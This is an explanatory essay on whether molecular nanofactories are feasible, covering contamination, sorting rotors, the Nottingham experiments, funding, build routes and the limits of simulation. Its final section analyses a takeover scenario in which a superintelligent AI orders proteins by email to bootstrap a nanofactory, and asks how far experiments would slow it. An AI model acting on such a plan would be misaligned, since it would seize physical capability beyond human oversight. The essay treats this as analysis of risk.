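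Thermodynamics therefore allows assembly but requires energy for it and limits its speed, since heat has to leave as fast as the machine produces it. Freitas has used the same reasoning to argue that runaway replicators could not spread both quickly and secretly. According to Rintamaki, he considers an outbreak possible but thinks its waste heat would reveal it in time for people to stop it. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that converted all the carbon in living things within a day would release heat about as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight, though slower replicators would be harder to notice.

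### Why reactive tools need a vacuum

Gas molecules at pressure p strike a surface at a rate, per unit of area, of

p / √(2πmkT)

where m is the mass of one molecule. In air at atmospheric pressure, that is about three billion strikes per square nanometre every second. An exposed radical would meet an oxygen molecule within about ten billionths of a second, so the chemistry has to take place in a sealed workspace.

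Laboratory vacuums are good enough for early work. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that at 10⁻⁹ torr, about a trillionth of an atmosphere, stray gas would spoil an exposed radical after about 1,000 seconds. A tool working at Drexler's speed would complete a billion operations in that time, so the gas would ruin about one operation in a billion.

Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, so this vacuum would be clean enough for it. But the vacuum is a million times too dirty for more advanced systems, which are supposed to make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

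A small enclosure can be free of gas molecules most of the time, even in an imperfect vacuum. At 10⁻⁹ torr, a cubic micrometre contains a gas molecule only about 1/31,000 of the time. The Nanofactory Collaboration says that even a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres would hold far less than one molecule on average, but the correct figure is about a third of a molecule.

A single nitrogen-sized molecule in a cubic-micrometre box would hit each square nanometre of the walls about 120 times a second. A reactive molecule such as oxygen would soon hit an exposed radical and bond to it. It would spoil only one or two sites, because once bonded it would no longer move around the box. The damage in a sealed box therefore depends on how many reactive molecules get in, so a designer needs to know how many enter per operation.

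### Letting the right molecules in

Jones's fifth challenge is to design, atom by atom, a rigid valve or pump that admits a chosen molecule and keeps out oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency". He writes that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the connections to the outside cause all the problems. A nanofactory has to take in raw materials and deliver products, and a medical machine would have to do so in body fluids, which contain a vast mixture of molecules. Drexler's supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes, but Jones replies that these work because they are flexible, and that they only have to favour the right molecule most of the time.

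Drexler's answer is the sorting rotor, a disc set into the wall of the workspace with pockets around its rim. Freitas describes a version with 12 pockets and about 100,000 atoms, including its housing. Each pocket fits one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule outside the workspace, the disc turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the inside. At 86,000 turns a second, one rotor could deliver a million molecules a second.

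A single rotor would let some unwanted molecules through, so Drexler arranges several in a cascade, each purifying the output of the one before. If every stage improves the ratio of wanted to unwanted molecules by a factor of 10,000, five stages improve it by a factor of 10²⁰. Freitas calculates that this would be enough to purify a liquid containing one part per billion of the desired molecule until fewer than one molecule in 10¹⁰ is foreign. For longer or better-supplied cascades, he cites Drexler's figure of less than one in 10¹⁵.

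The physical requirements of each stage are modest. To select one molecule over another by 10,000 to one, a pocket has to bind the first about 0.24 eV more strongly, roughly the strength of two hydrogen bonds. Freitas estimates that each stage uses 10 to 40 zJ per molecule. Even at the higher figure, purifying enough acetylene for a kilogram of carbon in five stages would take about 5 megajoules, a quarter of the energy in the assembly example.

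### How clean is clean enough?

No system can exclude foreign molecules perfectly, as Jones himself pointed out when a reader proposed filtering the supply to 100% purity. Moving a molecule from concentration c₁ to concentration c₂ takes at least kT ln(c₂/c₁) of work. If the concentration inside must be exactly zero, the work needed to expel the last foreign molecules has no upper limit. This physical limit rules out the valve Jones asked for if his 100% is taken literally.

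But because of the logarithm, the minimum energy needed to get close to perfect purity is small. Each tenfold improvement in purity takes at least 10 zJ more per molecule expelled. Keeping a contaminant 10¹⁵ times rarer inside than outside takes at least 0.9 eV per molecule expelled.

An assembler must let in few enough foreign molecules for its errors to be tolerable. Another of Jones's readers suggested a "6 sigma level of success", which in industry usually means 3.4 faults per million. That would be far too lax, because a device taking in a million molecules a second would admit a few foreign ones every second. Each device in the kilogram example handles about five billion acetylene molecules. If one molecule in 10¹⁰ were foreign, about 40% of the devices would receive at least one during the job, compared with only one device in 200,000 if the rate were one in 10¹⁵.

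Whether a real cascade could reach such figures is an open design question. Multiplying the stages together assumes that each one catches contaminants the others miss. A contaminant might pass all five if it closely resembles the raw material or clings to the molecule it arrives with. Freitas notes that the pockets can differ from stage to stage, which would help. Molecules could also slip between the rotor and its housing. A water molecule is less than 0.3 nm across, so the gap has to be narrower than that and still let the rotor turn freely.

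The outside of the rotor can clog too. A reader proposed thousands of channels, so that the machine could switch away from blocked ones. That would work for occasional blockages, but Jones told the Nottingham debate that protein is the stickiest thing in the world, and in blood it might coat every channel at once.

A desktop factory would have easier ways to control contamination. Its operators could buy purified gas, pass it through ordinary filters and use conventional vacuum pumps, leaving the rotors to remove what remained. They could also make products in batches and open the door only when no reactive tools were exposed, although water from the air would stick to the walls and they would have to bake it off before starting again. The objection is much more serious for a replicator in a pond, which would have none of this equipment.

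Products are easier to handle than raw materials, because a finished part with a surface covered in hydrogen atoms can tolerate air. Freitas and Merkle call the layout of Drexler's smallest assembler an "extruding brick". If the finished block fits closely in the opening as it comes out, the block itself can seal the opening.

### Tools that react with each other

Some contamination would come from the machinery itself, where seals could not prevent it. In the calculations on the germanium tool, for example, loaded tools could fuse or take hydrogen from each other. Either reaction would ruin at least one tool, and the loss of hydrogen would also create a new reactive site.

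These reactions only happen at very short range. If the design keeps every loaded tool at least a nanometre beyond the reach of its neighbours, a tool with a typical thermal displacement of 0.02 nm would have to stray at least 50 times that far to touch one. Thermal motion would essentially never carry it that far. For tools that work alone, spacing them this way solves the problem and takes up only a little more room.

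Crowding is harder to avoid when two tools have to work on the same atom, as in the drawing that Moriarty criticised. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists crowding among tools as a problem that needs more study, and suggests long, narrow handles to let the tips get closer together. But halving the width of a solid rod makes it 16 times less stiff in bending, so a tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m would drop to about 0.6 N/m, and thermal vibration would move its tip four times as far. A designer can shorten the handle to recover the stiffness, but only until the bulkier parts behind the two tips collide.

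Capping offers some protection. A factory could cap its tools with iodine, as CBN does, and leave the caps on during transport until shortly before each tool is used. It would then have to collect the discarded iodine, which is itself a contaminant.

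## Cost, tools and the missing route from today's laboratories

Every design for a nanofactory assumes that someone already has the machinery to make its parts. Experimenters today would have to build the first assembler with ordinary chemistry, probe microscopes and modest budgets. Many objections concern this practical problem, but some of them also depend on whether a workable design exists.

### How a critic came to try the experiment

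A molecular tool is far too small for a microscope to grip, so it needs a handle. In 2004 Freitas proposed laying the tool molecule on a surface and growing diamond on it from a hot gas until the crystal formed an upside-down pyramid, with the tool at its point. The microscope would then pick up the pyramid by its broad end.

Phoenix had asked Moriarty to expand on some of his criticisms of Drexler's ideas, made at a public event in London. Moriarty answered with an eight-page letter, much of it about this scheme, and Jones posted it that December as the first instalment of *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow in the right shape, and Jones thought it probably would not. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, lowering a broken microscope tip onto the molecule so that the two bonded. Moriarty replied that Freitas himself had called this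 an inferior tool because the position, orientation and stiffness of the molecule would be "poorly controlled". When Phoenix said that experimenters had already grown diamond handles on molecules, Moriarty answered that they had grown ordinary crystals, not inverted pyramids.

The full set of letters, which Jones published in January 2005, ran to 56 pages. In them Moriarty worked out a seven-step sequence for a basic demonstration, which required the experimenter to switch tools partway through. A microscope with two tips could avoid the switch, but he thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect even that within five years. He also warned that completing one cycle would not "open the flood gates", because *Nanosystems* has no strategy for getting from the first stage, building diamond in a vacuum, to the later ones.

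The exchange ended with Moriarty and Freitas agreeing to continue in private as collaborators and to submit any results for publication, whether they helped or hurt the case for mechanosynthesis. Moriarty insisted that this was no endorsement, and said the debate had "firmed up" his opposition to Drexler's larger vision. But he was willing to attempt one or two reactions if someone could describe a plausible way to do them.

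The handle turned out to be a practical obstacle. CBN's experimenters later worked without a handle by standing their tool molecules on a flat surface and moving the building site instead of the tools.

### Ten months on diamond

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Moriarty £1.53 million (about $3 million at the time) for a five-year project called "Digital Matter? Towards Mechanised Mechanosynthesis". According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the experiments were due to begin in October 2008. Freitas and Merkle had prepared for them by calculating 65 reaction sequences for nine tools, including the reactions needed to recharge the tools and make more of them. The plan was to build the first of these tools with a probe microscope.

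Before building anything on diamond, the Nottingham group had to image its atoms. Moriarty later told titotal that ten months of work with an atomic force microscope produced "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images. Others had already imaged diamond with a scanning tunnelling microscope, but Moriarty considered the force microscope essential because the aim was to drive reactions by force.

One reason for the failure was the difficulty of repairing damaged tips. Over silicon, an operator can usually repair a tip on the spot with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this. The group had to move each damaged tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back, which was often frustratingly slow. The other reason was that a good diamond surface takes much more work to prepare than a silicon one, where heating routinely leaves large, flat terraces.

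After about a year the group switched to silicon and had more success. It used the force of the tip to flip tilted pairs of surface atoms from one side to the other. This was chemistry driven by force alone, but it added nothing to the surface.

Both difficulties seem solvable with better equipment. Another group has imaged diamond's atoms with a force microscope. CBN's work also suggests that the force microscope was less essential than Moriarty thought, since its experimenters found their sites with a tunnelling microscope, turned off the voltage and simply pushed. To do the same on diamond, they would need a flat diamond terrace, perhaps made conductive by a little boron. A damaged tip would matter less, because each of their tools is a separate molecule and they can move on to the next.

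titotal concluded in 2023 that all the calculations of tools for diamond had been useless for building a nanofactory, at least until imaging improved. That now looks too harsh. The tool that CBN used to put carbon on silicon is a close relative of the calculated ones, which also held their carbon with germanium.

### A timetable with nanofactories by 2030

The Nanofactory Collaboration began informally in the autumn of 2000, when Freitas and Merkle were both at Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. Almost all of them worked on theory, and titotal found only one experimental team, Moriarty's.

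Their plan had four stages. They would first demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures under computer control, then find a way to do this in many places at once, and finally build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. By late 2026 experimenters had completed only part of the first stage, using silicon instead of diamond.

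Earlier forecasts were also too optimistic. In a 1999 passage quoted by titotal, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's rough date for molecular nanotechnology had been 2015, and that his own guess was no later than 2010.

However, the Collaboration's timetable depended on money that never came. It assumed "ideal" funding of $1–5 million a year for the first five years, and expected a successful demonstration to attract much larger sums from companies and governments. The Foresight Institute's *advanced nanofactories in twenty years* reports that Freitas estimated the whole effort would take 20 years and about $1 billion. Participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The ten-year total was $3.8 million, less than half of one percent of Freitas's estimate.

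The missed dates are therefore weak evidence that the chemistry is impossible. But nobody has tested whether a billion dollars would have been enough, and there is no comparable project on which to base an estimate. Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that, optimistically, microscopists might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but with no way to make them in quantity. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

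### Too little money or too little promise?

Proponents usually blame slow progress on a lack of funding, while critics say scientists stayed away because the idea was unpromising. Jones and the technology blogger Brian Wang argued about this at length on Soft Machines, in the comments under Jones's list of six challenges.

Wang compared molecular nanotechnology, which had received almost no public money, with fusion power, which had received billions of dollars a year for more than 40 years. He thought it unreasonable to ask nanotechnology's supporters to prove their case with volunteers in their spare time. He added that computers were only just becoming powerful enough for the work, and that young scientists avoided a subject their seniors mocked. Another reader was running his own experiment with private money given "essentially on a charity basis". He needed less than $1 million for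 the whole study but had no idea where to apply for it.

Jones replied that money was available but few scientists asked for it, because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". He compared it with DNA nanotechnology. After going through more than 500 papers that cited one important paper from 1998, he guessed that several hundred people worldwide were working on related problems. No government had launched a grand programme, and leading researchers in that field also complained about funding, but scientists had seen the early results and joined in. Equipment was available too, because companies had sold easy-to-use probe microscopes since the mid-1990s and most serious research universities had several.

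Jones said he would reject a $50 million proposal for a development programme but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies. He had also supported a British project on "matter compilation via molecular manufacturing", led by Moriarty, which won about $1.7 million.

The comparison with DNA shows that a field can grow without a large programme, but it is not quite fair. As Wang pointed out, the billions spent on sequencing the human genome had already produced tools and trained people. A laboratory can order DNA strands from a supplier and see within weeks whether they fold as planned, whereas mechanosynthesis may take years of building instruments before it yields a result. Scientists who need to publish have good reason to choose DNA, even if both approaches would eventually work.

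The two explanations also reinforce each other. A field without results attracts few scientists, and with few scientists it attracts little money and produces few results. Rintamaki thinks the loss of scientific momentum did more harm than the loss of funding, because for years other scientists derided the subject as pseudoscience. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008) announced a plan for the field that more than 70 researchers, theorists and business leaders had spent three years on. Rintamaki reports that nobody funded the plan. When Jones wrote in 2008 of 15 years of intense research, Freitas and Merkle answered that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years, not 15 years".

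The best evidence is what happened once the work was funded. Private money had begun to arrive by 2008, when Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. CBN's later programme had its own vacuum laboratories, custom-built microscopes and chemists to make the tools. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) counts about 47 authors on the company's May 2026 paper on placing carbon, nearly twice as many people as the entire Collaboration had in 2010.

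This favours Wang's explanation for the first step, because a large, steady effort achieved it after a small one had not. It is much weaker evidence that money would solve the later steps. Jones recalled the physicist Laurence Eaves telling proponents that they kept saying this or that was no showstopper, "But I don't see any show-starters." Placing carbon on silicon is arguably the first result of the kind Eaves found missing.

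### How long one tool would take

Even a microscope that placed one atom a second, day and night, without a mistake would be very slow. The table compares this rate with the million atoms a second that Drexler proposed for each device.

| Product | Atoms | At one a second | At a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm in *Nanosystems* | 4 million | 46 days | 4 seconds |
| A cubic micrometre of diamond | 180 billion | 5,600 years | 2 days |
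| A gram of carbon | 5 × 10²² | 1.6 quadrillion years | 1.6 billion years |

The slowness comes mainly from the microscope's size. A part of mass m on a mounting of stiffness k_s vibrates naturally at a frequency of

f = √(k_s/m) / 2π

and an operator who tries to move it much faster than this will shake it instead of steering it. The arm in *Nanosystems* has a mass of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, so with a stiffness of 10 N/m its frequency is nearly two billion cycles a second. A microscope has to move parts weighing grams, which typically limits it to some thousands of cycles a second. Rintamaki wrote that the arm could place atoms only as fast as a probe microscope, but a reader, Mark Friedenbach, objected that a nanoscale arm would not have the microscope's bulky drives. The formula supports Friedenbach. An arm that small could complete a million movements a second with plenty of room to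 spare, though the reactions might not keep up.

Small machines also have far fewer atoms to copy. At Drexler's speed, the arm could place as many atoms as it contains in four seconds. A one-kilogram microscope placing one atom a second would need 1.6 quintillion years to place as many as it contains.

Even a million microscope tips, each placing one atom a second, would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram of material. The largest arrays at the time of the Nottingham letters were experimental data-storage devices such as IBM's Millipede. As Moriarty pointed out, Millipede's tips all moved together, and they pressed dents into heated plastic in the open air. Parallel microscopes might make a few useful parts, but they could not supply a factory.

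Tools that make more tools would change this completely, even if they were slow. An arm that copied itself at one atom a second would double in number every 46 days, and the 52 doublings needed for a factory's 5 × 10¹⁵ arms would take less than seven years. A whole assembler needs more than an arm. Drexler's smallest has about 20 million atoms, so at the same rate the 52 doublings would take 33 years.

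The shortage of tips is a practical obstacle, but how to run them all at once is an open design question. CBN's experimenters look at the site after each push and decide what to do next. In its list of remaining challenges, the Collaboration says that eliminating such step-by-step testing is "probably key" to building with vast numbers of tips. Without testing, reactions that work 93% of the time are useful only for the shortest jobs. A designer would have to find reactions reliable enough to run unchecked, or give every arm its own means of checking, which adds parts that the machine must then copy.

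The Collaboration is encouraged by the example of computers. Placing every atom in a kilogram of diamond takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Collaboration estimates that the transistors in a desktop computer switch about 10²⁴ times a day without error. The comparison shows that engineers can make simple operations extremely reliable. But placing atoms differs from switching transistors because a misplaced atom stays in the product, while a transistor returns to its starting state.

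In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) tries to show that growing from one machine to a factory would be manageable. The paper describes a system of many small fabricators that could duplicate itself, and works through its power supply, control and tolerance of radiation damage. But the design starts with a working fabricator and does not explain how to make that first one.

### Two routes to the first machine

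A machine can be stable and efficient once built, yet impossible to build starting from today's tools. A stone arch stands only when it is complete, so builders need a wooden frame to hold the stones until the last one is in place. If no material could serve as a frame, arches would be physically possible but nobody could build one. In the sixth of his challenges on Soft Machines, Jones asks what intermediate tools or structures would make it possible to build a nanofactory.

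Proponents have proposed two routes. Freitas and Merkle prefer to improve probe microscopes until the instruments can build diamond parts directly, while Drexler prefers to start with proteins, DNA and similar molecules and move in stages to stiffer materials.

The advantage of the direct route is that it begins with the right kind of chemistry. It leads from today's four-atom chains to solid parts, then to small machines assembled from those parts. But every structure built so far remains bonded to the silicon beneath it, and a machine needs parts that can be detached. The Collaboration suggests building on detachable piers, or on a sacrificial layer that a liquid could dissolve. It also calls for grippers that can pick up a finished part, hold it while another fits into place, and let go. No one has demonstrated any of this with parts made by mechanosynthesis. The first small arm would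 also need a motor and a way to receive instructions, long before a factory existed to make either.

These design questions remain open because nobody has shown that a part can be attached strongly enough to build on and still detach undamaged. Critics also had little to examine for many years. Freitas and Merkle wrote a full research programme for the direct route in 2008 but did not publish it until 2025.

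The second route, which Drexler (2015) outlined at a US Department of Energy workshop, avoids some of these problems. Molecules would assemble themselves into simple positioning machines, which would work in solution and move one step at a time in response to outside signals, like the motors in a 3D printer. The machines would add prefabricated molecular blocks to chosen sites. In ordinary self-assembly, each component has to carry the information about where it belongs, so a complicated structure needs complicated components. A positioning machine would supply that information, so the blocks could be simple.

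Chemists have demonstrated parts of this. titotal describes a molecular arm, made by a British team, that picks up a cargo molecule on one side and sets it down on the other. Changes in the solution's acidity drive each step.

Self-assembly also produces machines in very large numbers. A millilitre of solution at one billionth of a mole per litre, a typical concentration for folded DNA structures, contains about 600 billion copies. If each could add one block of 1,000 atoms every second, they would need less than three years to place as many atoms as there are in a gram of carbon. All of them would have to respond to the same signals and make the same product, but a factory's first parts could well be identical.

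Heat would shake such machines, but placing large blocks tolerates more shaking than placing single atoms. A protein rod the size of the arm in *Nanosystems* would have a stiffness of roughly 0.4 N/m, so heat would typically move its end by 0.1 nm. If the rod were aimed at one of two carbon atoms 0.25 nm apart, its end would be closer to the wrong atom about one time in nine. For sites 2 nm apart, an error would require the end to move ten times its typical distance, which would essentially never happen.

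Moriarty has different worries about self-assembly. He told GiveWell that the pieces must bind weakly at first so they can slide into place, then strongly so the product holds together. Some proteins do this by forming covalent bonds between sulphur atoms after they fold. He also said that researchers had very little idea how to get from 20-nanometre structures to millimetre-sized ones.

### From water to vacuum

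Jones knows the soft route well because its first half resembles his own programme. He objects to the second half, which he calls a transition between "two completely incompatible environments, and two incompatible design philosophies". Protein machines generally need water and random motion, whereas diamond-building tools need a dry, clean space and minimal motion. An engineer cannot turn protein machines into diamond-building tools through small improvements if every intermediate machine works badly in both environments. Jones added that nobody could judge whether the transition was feasible without a concrete proposal.

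In a reply posted under the challenges, Michael Vassar said the objection amounted to "it hasn't been done so it probably can't be done". This is unfair, because Jones had given a specific reason to expect trouble and asked for a specific design.

Another reader gave a better reply, citing work by Phoenix and Tihamer Toth-Fejel on silsesquioxanes, which are small cages of silicon and oxygen with organic groups at their corners. These blocks are much stiffer than protein. If soft machines could join them in solution, the second generation of machines could be stiffer than the first without leaving the liquid. Single-celled algae called diatoms are some encouragement, because they use proteins to make glassy shells in water, though they don't control the position of every atom. A solid glass rod the size of Drexler's arm would have a stiffness of about 8 N/m, close to Freitas's figure for small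 diamond-like parts.

The environments are also less separate than Jones's description suggests, since some enzymes work almost without water. More importantly, a machine can stay in water if its products can be moved to a vacuum. CBN's chemists already make tool molecules in flasks, and its experimenters use them in a vacuum at 4 K. Soft machines might similarly build larger tools, or whole stiff arms, that engineers would dry and install in a vacuum chamber. Small rigid molecules survive this treatment, but it is an open design question whether an arm with thousands of blocks and working joints would.

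titotal doubts that the soft route would help even then. A protein machine would not stop two reactive tools from sticking to each other, and a computer-controlled microscope would hold a tool more steadily than a "wiggly" biological one could. Both points are correct if the soft machine has to do the diamond chemistry itself. They are less damaging if its job is to make large numbers of stiff arms, which microscopes cannot do.

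In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, based on a presentation to the National Academies committee, Phoenix (2005) argued that any of several pathways might lead to molecular manufacturing. For example, if microscopes cannot release their parts, self-assembled machines might still supply them. But every route to a diamond nanofactory eventually requires reactive tools that can build solid, three-dimensional parts in a clean space, reliably and without constant inspection. If no design can do that, having several routes will not help, however much money or skill the designer has.

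## How far intelligence could replace experiment, equipment and time

A skilled enough designer might find the missing tools by calculation and do much less laboratory work. The laws that govern atoms and electrons are known, so in principle anyone could predict which bond will break when a tool pulls away. But titotal, who simulates atoms and electrons for a living, advises readers to "forget the dream of advances in theory rendering experiment unnecessary".

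### Why exact calculation runs out

Electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. An exact calculation starts with a list of orbitals, the states that a single electron can occupy, and considers every way of distributing the electrons among them. If each orbital holds at most one electron, n electrons in M orbitals have

M! / (n! (M − n)!)

possible arrangements, and the computer has to find how much each one contributes.

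*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such calculation up to May 2025, for a single magnesium atom. Placing the atom's 12 electrons in 100 orbitals gives just over 10¹⁵ arrangements, and the job took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Two magnesium atoms, with 24 electrons in 200 orbitals, would have about 6 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Adamantane, the small cage in CBN's tools, has 76 electrons and would have about 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements at the same ratio of orbitals to electrons. Leaving out the inner electrons of each carbon atom, which take little part in bonding, reduces this only to about 10⁷³. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so no computer built from it could store the list.

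Greater intelligence cannot make this method practical, but it might find a better one. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. The model has 113 electrons and, by the formula above, more than 10³⁶ arrangements. Many researchers had thought it too hard for ordinary computers to simulate and used it as a standard task for future quantum computers.

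Zhai and colleagues realised that the cluster has many competing states, each fairly simple on its own. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of quick calculations, applied more accurate methods to the best ones, and extrapolated to estimate the exact energy. They put their error at about 0.04 eV, the usual standard of "chemical accuracy". No experiment can measure this energy, so their main check was that two very different methods agreed. They calculated it for only one fixed arrangement of nuclei, but a designer of tools needs it at many points along a reaction. Still, the work shows that insight can sometimes replace an impossible amount of computing, and a superintelligence would presumably have such insights more often.

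### What density functional theory gives up

Most researchers settle for an approximation. Density functional theory replaces the enormous list of arrangements with the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, and a theorem from 1964 guarantees that it determines the lowest energy. In practice the energy of the electrons is a sum of four terms:

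E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the energy of their average repulsion. E_xc covers everything else, and nobody knows the exact formula for it. With an approximate formula, computing time typically grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as big takes about eight times as long. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026) describes the theory as the method the field relies on most, and repeats an old complaint that many people use it as a black box.

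The simpler approximate formulas miss much of the van der Waals attraction, so users add a separate correction for it. Common versions also let each electron slightly repel itself, and *The rise and fall of stretched bond errors* (2026) notes that they underestimate reaction barriers. One popular remedy improves the barriers because two errors happen to cancel, but they may not cancel in a new reaction. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) reports that for solids, some formulas from the 1990s often outperform their more elaborate successors.

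An error of 0.1 eV in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about 50-fold at room temperature and by a factor of 3.5 million at 77 K. Cooling a machine steadies its arms but makes its reaction rates much harder to predict.

A designer can work around errors in calculated energies by choosing reactions whose energy margin is larger than the likely error. In CBN's first experiments, moving hydrogen from silicon to the carbon tool was calculated to release about 2 eV, and the reaction nearly always took place. The margin was much smaller for placing carbon on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* gives the strength of the carbon pair's bond as 5.213 eV to the tool and 5.184 eV to silicon, a difference of only 0.03 eV, which is too small to resolve even with chemical accuracy. The team acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the result from these figures,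 and the tool left its carbon on the silicon about half the time.

The redesigned tool, which removed silicon in every trial, had a calculated margin of 0.30 eV. A superintelligence could search millions of possible tools for similarly wide margins. Some reactions a factory needs might not have such a margin, though, because a tool for placing atoms must hold its load firmly and still release it.

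### Learning the forces from examples

Density functional theory is too slow to simulate thousands of atoms for more than a very short time. Researchers therefore train neural networks on the forces it calculates for many arrangements of atoms. The networks can then predict the forces in new arrangements with a tiny fraction of the computation.

These models can save much of the work on familiar chemistry. Marks, Vandezande and Gomes (2026), in *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested six fast methods for finding the transition states of 58 reactions. A transition state is the highest-energy point on the easiest route from the starting molecules to the products. The best model succeeded 96.6% of the time. The final refinement still used density functional theory, but for organic molecules it needed fewer than four steps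 per reaction, 94–96% fewer than in a conventional search.

The models do much worse on unfamiliar chemistry, which any assembler would involve a lot of. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained models on simple carbon compounds and tested them on related ones. Most models trained on chains of two to six carbon atoms did well on chains of up to 13. But models trained on alcohols and aldehydes failed on carboxylic acids, such as the one in vinegar, even though the acid group combines parts found in the training molecules. In four of the five tests, errors were often ten times higher than on familiar molecules. Starting with a model already trained on millions of molecules made little difference.

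Programs that propose transition states directly can make large errors when a single atom in a reaction is replaced with another element. *Beyond the Training Domain* (2026) reports that one program's energies for such reactions were wrong by an average of about 15 eV, more than four times the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. CBN's most reliable tool came from a substitution of this kind.

A model can also be right about a molecule at rest on a surface and wrong about what happens as it leaves. In *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched for hidden faults in a widely used model. The model predicted how strongly carbon monoxide binds to copper to within 0.04 eV of experiment. But it also predicted an energy barrier of about 0.2 eV as the molecule moved away, where density functional theory found almost none. At room temperature, a false barrier of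 that size would make the predicted escape about a thousand times too slow. A tool withdrawing from a workpiece follows a similar path. The agent chose the test itself, which suggests that AI can find some of these faults without help, but the human researchers confirmed this one using density functional theory, which is slower.

The usual remedy is active learning, in which software runs new quantum calculations where the model's predictions appear uncertain, then retrains the model on the results. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists bond breaking and transition states among the hardest cases. Active learning depends on good estimates of the model's error, which are often poor. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, in tests of one common model, the correlation between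 estimated and actual error ranged from about −0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would be perfect.

Researchers can do better by choosing the chemistry in advance. *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces* (2026) describes a model for carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon that can simulate bonds forming between diamond and silicon nitride at pressures of up to 230,000 atmospheres. It doesn't include the germanium in CBN's carbon-placing tool, but anyone with enough computing power could add it. More computing of the same kind would not correct errors in density functional theory, because the model learns those too. To find these errors, a designer has to compare the results with more exact calculations on small pieces, or with experiments.

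### Could a new machine work at the first attempt?

Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by email and soon has a nanofactory, allows little time for such experiments. The essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* objects to this as follows:

1. To design a new kind of self-copying machine, an AI must know how the parts affect one another and their surroundings.
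2. Much of this information does not exist, because nobody has built or tested such parts.
3. Simulating the whole machine from the laws of physics would take far too much computing.
4. The AI must therefore run experiments, build prototypes and learn how they fail.
5. Only first-rate laboratories can do this work, and for now people run them.

The essay concludes that people could delay such machines by years if they wanted to, even if the AI needed much less data than a human scientist. It takes no position on whether the machines are possible. *Contra EY* makes a similar argument about delay and stresses that the AI would depend on people to do physical work.

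Engineers sometimes build complicated things that work the first time, such as a new circuit board. According to the essay, the board works because its makers use chips whose behaviour others have already measured. This is a good answer, but the second premise has since become a little weaker. CBN has published more than 700 trials of its tools, and a designer could treat the few reactions tested as proven components. Nobody has comparable data on a diamond bearing or a tool that reloads itself.

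A commenter on the essay disputed the third premise. Chip designers simulate a single transistor in detail, then use a simplified description of it to design the circuit. A designer of nanomachines could likewise run the most demanding calculations only for the basic parts. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Jones doubted that parts on shaking supports would.

Yudkowsky replied that people had argued the same way to him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, later predicted how most natural proteins fold. He added that design is easier than prediction, because a designer can choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways.

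That is a fair warning against calling a calculation hopeless just because the physics is complicated. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about half a century. Its success shows how much an AI can learn from a large body of data, and mechanosynthesis has very little data. This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's point about choosing predictable cases, since CBN's redesigned tool worked for roughly that reason.

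Drexler has also argued that engineers can succeed with incomplete knowledge. In a passage from *Radical Abundance* that another commenter quoted, he observes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks. The example supports both sides, because engineers can build a bridge without a complete theory of steel, but they still rely on someone having tested the steel.

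### How much would experiments slow a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would be necessary. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop remains. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

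1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If thinking takes up half the time a project needs, even making it infinitely fast only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain requires everything else to take no more than a tenth of the original time.

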